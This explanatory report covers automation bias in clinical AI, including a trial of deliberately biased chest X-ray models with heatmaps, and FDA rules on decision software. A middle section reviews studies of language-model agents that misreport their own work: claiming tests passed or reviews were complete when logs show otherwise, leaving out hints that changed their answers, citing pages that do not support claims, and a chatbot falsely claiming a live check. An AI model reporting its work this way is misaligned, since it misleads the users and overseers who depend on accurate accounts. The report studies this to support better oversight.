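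### How the researchers built in the bias

In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. The survey gave each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, participants separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had contributed to the respiratory failure.

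Participants first assessed two patients without AI predictions, to measure their unaided accuracy. For each of the next six patients, they saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. A reasonably accurate standard model produced the scores for three of these patients. For the other three, one of the scores was biased. Participants did not know which patients had a biased score. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

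ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three biases. Each participant encountered one of them:

| Disease | When the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | The patient had a body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

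The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers trained a model to predict a patient's age and presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. A high score for any one patient could easily be right, because very old people do get pneumonia more often, and obesity does raise the risk of heart failure.

### What the heatmaps showed

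About half the participants (226) also saw a heatmap over the X-ray, and the other 231 saw only the scores. The heatmaps came from a method called Grad-CAM. Inside an image model, each of many pattern detectors produces a coarse map of where in the picture its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the final score responds to each detector, and combines the maps accordingly:

heat at a location = Σ (effect of the detector on the score × strength of its pattern there), with negative totals set to zero

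The hottest regions of a heatmap are those that raised the score most. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap covered part of the lung. The model that was actually predicting age produced heatmaps over the collarbones, ribs and spine, because bones become less dense with age. Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that the biased heart failure model's heatmap highlighted body fat.

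A heatmap is an explanation, but it also comes close to showing a dependency, because it shows which part of the input a prediction relies on. It does not show which feature of that part the model is using. A clinician who sees the collarbones highlighted has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density reflects age, and that the model is using age as a proxy for pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to notice the fault and disregard the predictions.

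The trial's design also favoured the heatmaps. They appeared only when a score was above 50, according to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations. The planted errors were all high scores, so every one came with a heatmap. The researchers' example of a realistic bias is a model that underestimates heart failure in women because doctors have underdiagnosed it in the past. Such a model would give some sick women low scores, and under the trial's rule their doctors would see no heatmap.

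### Results

Without AI, participants made 73.0% of their judgements correctly. With it, they had these results:

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

A fall of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong judgement in every nine. Most of the fall was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. We would expect this if they were following the model's false alarms.

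With biased predictions, heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps probably did not undo all of the harm, because clinicians who had them were still 9.1 points below their unaided accuracy (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 13.2). But they could have recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost to biased predictions, or made accuracy slightly worse. The university's article says heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, but the interval is too wide to establish that. A true gain of five points would mean one fewer wrong judgement in every 20, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile.

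Judging by the width of the interval, the trial would have needed roughly nine times as many clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of 2.3 points.

### What clinicians knew about bias

According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. Someone unaware of such bias has little reason to see a heatmap over the ribs as a sign of it, and might assume that the model had found something subtle or that the heatmap was imprecise.

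The researchers also considered other explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. Clinicians may need training and practice with heatmaps, and a description in words might work better than a picture. The participants were younger than clinicians in general, and they were people who decide on treatment, whereas radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. But the editorial published with the trial warned that time pressure on real wards would probably make automation bias worse.

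Doctors may have become more aware of the problem. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians published in 2025, 62% were concerned that AI might replicate human biases. But academics may follow the subject more closely than most hospital staff, and a doctor can worry about bias in general without knowing what to look for in an X-ray.

### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

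Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much it matters whether people know which spurious cue to look for. A spurious cue is a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. They mention a real model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

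The researchers planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One was a hospital's name tag, another was a pattern of stripes, and the third was a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the associated one more than 85% of the time. They then examined three kinds of explanation:

- heatmaps and similar methods, which score each part of the image
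- concept scores, which measure how far a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen to test, such as "hospital tag"
- the training examples that most influenced a prediction

Heatmaps from a faulty model highlighted the tag when an image contained it. But a user who doesn't suspect the tag may only inspect images without it, and on those the explanations gave no reliable sign of the fault. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it. The filter in the chest X-ray trial may have posed a similar problem, since a filter can alter a whole picture and leave no particular region to highlight.

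Heatmaps also gave false alarms, sometimes highlighting the tag when the model did not rely on it. A clinician who sees the ribs highlighted therefore cannot be sure that the model is faulty. A faulty model can also give the right answer, since some of the 85-year-olds it labels as having pneumonia do have it.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model themselves, then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of them knew in advance that the model might rely on spurious cues. These were the median ratings:

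| Explanation | Sound model, no advance notice | Faulty model, no advance notice | Sound model, advance notice | Faulty model, advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people without advance notice to reject the faulty model. Only people who had both advance notice and concept scores did so. This conclusion is accurate, but the ratings are a little more encouraging than it suggests. People without advance notice rated the two models equally when they had no explanations, but rated the faulty one a point lower when they had heatmaps or concept scores, so they had apparently noticed something. The training examples seem to have made people warier of both models, which did not help them tell the two apart.

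*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a common measure for comparing kinds of explanation. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains traces of a fault, but a busy doctor would still have to recognise them.

### Why one patient seldom reveals a bias

If heatmaps worked as the researchers had hoped, a clinician could detect a biased model from a single patient's heatmap. Without that kind of evidence, the clinician has to compare the model's performance across groups of patients, which takes far more cases than most people would guess.

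Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients under 80 and 25% of patients aged 80 or over. A clinician learns that it was wrong about one 85-year-old. This error is 2.5 times as likely with this model as with an unbiased one that is wrong about 10% of patients of every age. A clinician who had thought there was a 5% chance of such a bias should now think there is about a 12% chance. Results from ten patients aged 80 or over would still not reliably show whether the model is biased. About a quarter of clinicians using the biased model would see at most one error in those ten patients, while about a quarter of those using the unbiased model would see two or more.

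To estimate how many cases would be enough, assume that four in five patients are under 80, and that the clinician wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (p < .05). If *p*₁ is the error rate for younger patients and *p*₂ the rate for older ones, the number of older patients needed is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ 4] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

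For error rates of 10% and 25%, this gives 7.85 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0225, or about 74 older patients. The clinician would see four times as many younger ones in the same period. Larger and smaller biases give these totals:

| Error rate under 80 | Error rate at 80 and over | Older patients needed | All patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | about 470 | about 2,350 |
| 10% | 25% | 74 | 370 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | 70 |

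The 370 patients have to be ones whose true diagnosis the clinician eventually learns. At one such patient a week, seeing them all would take about seven years. Participants in the chest X-ray trial saw three patients with biased predictions.

Even this assumes that the clinician already suspects that age matters and keeps written records. A clinician who checked ten unrelated characteristics, such as sex, weight and type of scanner, would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that appeared to matter when none did. A clinician who never learns the true diagnosis can only count disagreements with the model, some of which will be the clinician's own mistakes.

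Early experience can also mislead operators. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment had first seen the supposed AI get ten images right. The researchers included those ten to make it seem credible, and it then got 12 of the next 40 wrong.

A hospital can detect bias in the software much more easily than any one doctor can. If 50 clinicians each contributed one confirmed diagnosis a week, the hospital would have 370 cases in less than eight weeks, and a statistician could compare the groups. The clinicians would mainly have to record what they find.

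### Describing the training data

Developers could instead tell clinicians about the model's training data. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed such descriptions for ordinary users. According to *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), these cover how much data there is, who collected and labelled it, and the gender, race, age and country of the people in it. They also list recommended uses and potential problems.

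*Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, Anik's own account of the research, reports that all 17 people in a first round of interviews liked the idea, and that nine of them had not known machine learning could be unfair. A second study gave 27 people descriptions of four systems, and suggested that the descriptions could affect how much people trust a system and help them assess its fairness. These are judgements about a system as a whole, and the study does not establish that anyone would catch more of its wrong outputs.

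In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), Anik and Bunt came closer to measuring detection. They asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate the criticisms were. A correct criticism could help someone decide whether to buy the system, but it does not identify which applicants the system has misjudged. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt propose warning labels that state what descriptions of training data are not meant to do.

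If a diagnosis model came with a note that few patients in its training data were over 80, doctors would have a reason to be cautious with older patients. But they could not learn from the note whether the model overestimates or underestimates pneumonia in that group, or whether it performs any worse there at all. The biased pneumonia model in the 2023 trial predicted the wrong thing, and a note about patients' ages would not have revealed this fault if the model had learned from plenty of patients of every age.

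The same fault can occur in practice. The physician survey describes research by Obermeyer and colleagues on a widely used algorithm that assigned risk based on patients' health care costs instead of how ill they were. At a given risk score, Black patients were significantly sicker than white patients, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing extra care. Each score might have looked reasonable on its own, and researchers found the bias only by comparing many patients. Stating what the algorithm predicted would have given an alert reader a better clue to the bias than listing who was in the data.

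### Reporting performance by group

A developer or hospital that has already measured the error rate in each group could publish those rates. Clinicians would then not need the seven years of counting, and the rates would show the bias directly, unlike a description of the training data. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on how language models interpret urological images, recommends testing performance in groups chosen beforehand, on the population the hospital serves.

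A clinician who has the figures still has to decide whether to override the model. In the worked example, the model is correct for 75% of patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians in the 2023 trial were correct 73% of the time on their own. A clinician who was no more accurate than that with older patients would get slightly worse results by overriding the model for all of them.

It would help clinicians more to know whether the model tends to raise false alarms or miss cases. Suppose the hospital reported that half of the model's pneumonia alarms in patients over 80 were false, but that the model rarely missed a case. Clinicians could then check those alarms more carefully and leave the other predictions alone. But published figures can only cover the groups that somebody thought to test. A table of results by age, sex and weight would not have exposed the model that responded to the X-ray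 filter.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Later studies also found that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate, including the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on withholding suspect predictions. Most of the wrong predictions in that experiment were mistakes a trained model made without any planted bias, so the artificial models in the earlier trial probably don't fully explain the harm it found.

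The losses in accuracy were larger among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (18 points) than among physicians (10 points). Clinicians who had used decision support before lost 9 points, compared with 12 for those who had not. When the software withheld its suspect predictions, the experienced users returned to their unaided accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 points. Jabbour and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, so experience with decision support may not explain the difference.

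*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) tested radiographers and radiography students with a poorly performing AI that displayed heatmaps. The AI's feedback improved accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6% and radiographers' by 4.3%. Heatmaps tended to make people unsure of their diagnosis. This doubt could be useful if it arose mainly when the AI was wrong, but doubt about correct diagnoses would only slow people down.

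Two 2026 reviews describe similar results from other studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than on their own. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's wrong answers too readily. A fluent written answer may be harder to doubt than a score from 0 to 100, although that trial did not compare the two.

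The evidence on explanations agrees with the 2023 trial but is less direct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* had already cited research from before the trial in which making models easier to interpret sometimes made people worse at detecting mistakes. Neither paper settles whether heatmaps have the small benefit that the trial could not exclude.

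Telling people in advance that a system makes errors has had mixed results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even when they had been warned that the system was unreliable. Disclosure worked better in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Participants learned the AI's error rate in the first experiment and received a general warning in the second. Both groups made fewer mistakes and followed biased recommendations less than people who had no such information.

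In the third experiment, the general warning had little effect while the AI was giving advice, and people still followed its wrong suggestions. When they later classified cases on their own, however, the warning made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias. A hospital that relies on a general warning might therefore reduce bias in its doctors' later unaided diagnoses but do little to prevent errors while they are using the software.

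## Language models and agents that report their own sources

On flight 1951, the captain's display showed the wrong height, but it was the height that the autothrottle was using. A language model's statement about its sources may not match what it actually used. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate these statements as they generate any other text, so a model can produce the sentence "I checked the 2024 guideline" whether or not it has opened the guideline.

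This matters most with agents, which are language models that can use software to open files, search the web and run commands over many steps. A programmer may give an agent a task that takes an hour and read only its final message.

### Logs and summaries

The software around an agent carries out the model's tool calls (requests to open a file, retrieve a web page or run a command) and usually logs them. The model does not write this log, so an operator can use it to check the model's own summary.

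A log can show that a page reached the model, but not that the answer depended on it. It also doesn't record which facts the model learned in training. Tool output in the log can itself be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) lists things that such output may leave out, such as how much the tool searched, whether it cut a list of results short, and whether a number is an estimate. An agent that repeats this output accurately will still mislead its user, and a reviewer who reads the same text in the log may not notice what is missing.

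### How agents' reports differ from what they did

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' stated plans, tool-call logs and final reports. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used agents on their own software. They sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

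On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. Another language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed actions and wrong guesses.

The 9.4% is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so such a report could cover at most about 7% of the session. Few users want to read about every file an agent opened. More importantly, reports that covered few actions were not a sign of trouble. Reports on code that the developer later changed or removed left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did.

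Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. To find out whether reports then described the plan or the work, the researchers calculated a "repair" index:

repair = share of the report's steps that match the plan in order − share that match the log in order

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, then reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

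The index was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and its median was zero. It rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and the researchers conclude that reports drift back towards an abandoned plan. But some correlation would probably appear even if agents' plans had no influence on their reports, because the index can go higher when an agent skips more planned steps. If the log contains every planned step in order, any reported steps that match the plan must also match the log, so the index cannot be above zero.

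The individual cases are easier to interpret. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no command to do so.

The study does not establish how common such false claims are. The researchers used a language model to judge claims that simple rules could not match to the log. In a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 67% as supported, while hand coding found support for 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's judgments. An operator who asks one model to check another's report could get similarly lenient answers.

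### Incomplete work reported as complete

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions by hand against the preceding records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They also built a checker on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which flagged 87% of the claims that the annotators had judged false or unsupported, and 91% of its flags were right. Automated checking can evidently work much better than it did in the other study, although the checker and the annotators may share some mistakes.

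*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents disclose the files they have not read. Twelve models reviewed collections of documents or code in which the researchers had planted defects. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

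| What happened | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent left files unopened and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Agent left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left files unopened in 68% of reviews, and in four-fifths of those the user could not have learned this from the report. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came from a task whose defects were hard to find. But their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files, which they would not have known if the agents had falsely claimed that the review was complete.

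These rates come from five tasks that the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, so everyday rates may be lower. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the work to other agents. When gaps remained, the agents still failed to disclose them in their reports in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

### Influences that models do not mention

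Even a complete list of a model's inputs would not show which of them changed its answer. To test whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers can ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning, which some models write out before they answer.

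*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), as cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Their rates ranged from 40% to 90%, with an overall rate of 70% across the 10,276 answers changed by a hint.

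The two sets of figures are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that this was because the newer hints were more explicit, the criterion for a mention was broader and the model may have changed. Classifying the same answers in a second way raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. The tests show that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but they do not establish a fixed rate.

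Operators who read only the final answer would learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55% of 10,506 affected cases, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer did not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint may lead a model to stretch the meaning of a word, and the stretched argument appears in the reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. But an operator who wants to know which inputs mattered still needs to know about the hint. Running the question again without the hint would show its effect, much as Allegheny County's call screeners ran their tool with and without a particular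 relative.

### Citations that look right

Agents that research a topic on the web usually attach links to their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations of 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases, depending on the model.

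The method may have made the citations look worse than they were. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the earlier uncited sentences, including some it may not have been meant to support. The model that judged relevance also saw only 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied when judging support, evidence further down the page would have counted as missing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which 78–94% of citations were accurate, and a third test in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

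Two models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic, so a user who checked only for that would not have noticed the decline.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors arise in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. In many research systems, one agent summarises web pages, a second turns the summaries into notes and a third writes the report. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences tested. A component that summarised all the pages found in a search made mistakes in 62%, counting missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. In the system they examined most closely,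 the report-writing agent introduced 85% of the report's errors. Giving that agent excerpts from the original pages instead of notes, and telling it not to use uncited information, raised the share of properly cited claims by about five percentage points.

### A worked example

Suppose a town council asks an agent whether brighter street lights reduce burglary. The agent reports that "brighter street lighting cut burglaries by 21%" and links to a neighbouring city's evaluation. The evaluation is real, but the 21% fall was in streets that got both brighter lights and extra police patrols. In streets that got only the lights, burglaries fell by 4%, which could have been due to chance.

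One agent introduced the error by summarising the evaluation as "lighting trial: burglaries down 21%". A second agent then wrote the report from that note without reading the evaluation.

| What the reviewer checks | What the reviewer finds | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | A statement that it reviewed the evaluation | No |
| The link | A real evaluation of street lighting | No |
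| A search of the page for "21%" | The figure is there | No |
| The log | The tool returned only the first eighth of the page | No, but it is a reason to read further |
| The paragraph around the figure | The streets also had extra patrols | Yes |
| The results further down | Lights alone: a 4% fall, possibly chance | Yes, and it corrects the claim |

To catch this without repeating the research, the reviewer needs to see:

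- the exact claim beside the passage that is supposed to support it, with enough of the surrounding text to show what the city changed and where
- the version of the source that the agent retrieved, and its date
- how much of that source reached the model
- any notes that one agent passed to another

Yang and colleagues describe real cases in which some of these details would have helped. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported that everything was clean, but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. Another agent reported that a corrected version of a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the previous version.

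Reviewers need more than the whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

### Sources, explanations and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictitious model that was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of supporting details, with three links, or with both. The researchers call the supporting details an explanation, although these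 details need not describe how the model reached its answer.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct decisions, model right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct decisions, model right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

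The last two rows follow from the first two, and the bottom row also rests on the assumption that people would respond the same way to a more accurate model.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones (p = .002 for the difference between the two effects). But even with sources, people were correct only slightly more often than they would have been by tossing a coin. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly.

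The best display depends on the model's accuracy. Sources alone gave the best results in the experiment, but if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, people would do better with both. At 90%, they would do better still by accepting every answer.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Those who did still accepted nearly two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, but when the model was wrong they answered correctly more often than people who had links and did not open them (37% compared with 24%). Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

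Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. That did little harm here because the sources were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier evidence that citations can increase trust even when they provide weak support. Sources like the evaluation of street lighting might therefore leave anyone who does not read them worse off.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People can notice such contradictions without outside knowledge, but they still accepted 70% of the wrong answers that had them, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations (p = .002). The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed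 from the others in other ways.

### Cut-off dates and other stated limits

Some developers publish a model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Users could in principle apply this operating limit themselves by checking anything the model says about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model may know about events a few months after its stated cut-off, and that some developers don't publish one.

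Asking a model for its training cut-off date is even less reliable. In *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), a chatbot gave December 2022 when the correct date was December 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models may state too early a date and also invent events from long after their training ended.

A correct cut-off date can still mislead users. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which merged some places into others. Most of the models that knew about the reform gave current answers when the question mentioned it, but outdated answers when it didn't. A user who saw a cut-off date in 2026 would have had no reason to suspect the outdated answers.

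People sometimes act on a specific warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about an online marketplace's seller fees. The chatbot gave exact figures and attributed them to the marketplace's Help Center. After separate software warned that the figures might be out of date, the participant asked the chatbot whether they were current. The chatbot claimed to have made a live check, which it had no means of doing, and only a second warning exposed this. The participant's response to the first warning was sensible, but it relied on the chatbot to check its own answer.

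Less is known about how people respond when a report discloses that documents are missing. Smyth and colleagues counted such disclosures but did not test how readers responded to them. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents list what they have not yet checked, and say that the effect on readers' decisions remains to be tested.

Researchers have tested statements of uncertainty more often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but people generally got no better at choosing which advice to follow. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged but were no more accurate.

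More detail about the uncertainty may not help either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. One reason may be that models often give wrong answers high confidence scores.

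Two of the displays did change people's behaviour. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often (73%, compared with 67% for people without uncertainty information). Those who saw the diagram opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and also searched the web less. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. The scores in the diagram came from the same model that had written the answers.

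## Disclosure rules in US health care and the EU

In health care, governments have made disclosure either a legal duty or a way for developers to avoid stricter regulation. US law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. Another US rule, HTI-1, made suppliers of electronic health records provide standard facts about their predictive tools, but the government has repealed that requirement, effective 28 December 2026. The EU's AI Act will require instructions and human oversight for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest.

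### An alarm that stays silent

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Suppose a hospital's tool checks every patient's record each hour and sounds an alarm if it calculates a high risk of sepsis. It uses temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, white blood cell count and lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood during sepsis. The developer trained it on adults in general wards, few of whom were having chemotherapy. Chemotherapy can suppress the rise in white cells that helps the tool detect sepsis, so the tool misses more cases among these patients.

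A nurse is caring for a man on chemotherapy who is shivering and seems confused. The tool has raised no alarm. His lactate result is not back from the laboratory yet, so the tool has used a normal value in its place.

From the man's appearance alone, the nurse would put the chance of sepsis at 20%. Assume that the tool correctly stays silent for 90% of patients without sepsis. How far its silence should reassure the nurse then depends on its miss rate, the share of sepsis cases it fails to flag in patients like him:

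chance of sepsis after no alarm = (0.2 × miss rate) ÷ (0.2 × miss rate + 0.8 × 0.9)

| What the nurse knows | Miss rate | Chance of sepsis after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's average performance | 20% | 5% |
| It does worse during chemotherapy | 45% | 11% |
| It also lacks this patient's lactate result | 70% | 16% |

A nurse who knows only the average will be much too reassured. The developer can document the weakness with chemotherapy patients once for every hospital, but the software has to report the missing lactate result at the time because it concerns one patient on one night.

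### The FDA's exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) regulation of medical devices. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, rather than rely primarily on them, when deciding about an individual patient. A developer can meet this condition without showing that professionals catch more errors, because it concerns the software's intended use.

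According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA's guidance recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. An analysis in the National Law Review reports that the software should also give the professional relevant information about the patient and other knowns and unknowns. The 2022 version of the guidance gave missing, corrupted and unexpected input values as examples of unknowns, and recommended naming groups of patients for whom the algorithm was untested or performed unevenly.

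A nurse using software designed to follow this advice would learn about both problems. But a sepsis alarm probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. The 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a regulated device, because staff have to respond quickly.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the old guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed a separate condition that it must only support a professional's decision. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA now treats time pressure as a reason a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also considers how automated the software is, but has still not defined "time-critical". A developer might argue that a forecast of sepsis many hours ahead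 leaves time for review, while an alarm about a patient who is already deteriorating does not.

The FDA does not accept a disclosure as a substitute for regulating software as a device if the professional has no time to use it. This new reasoning fits the evidence from aviation, where the crew of flight 1951 had the least time to work out the fault when they most needed to. But regulating a sepsis alarm as a device does not necessarily mean a nurse sees more information. The FDA's recommendations about what to display are for developers seeking exemption from device regulation, so an approved alarm need not follow them.

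The revision also made it easier for exempt software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The helicopter experiment suggests this is risky, since a single recommended route swayed pilots who could see that it was wrong. But a list of alternatives would add little for a doctor if only one treatment is suitable.

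Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA Commissioner Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

### A standard label for predictive tools

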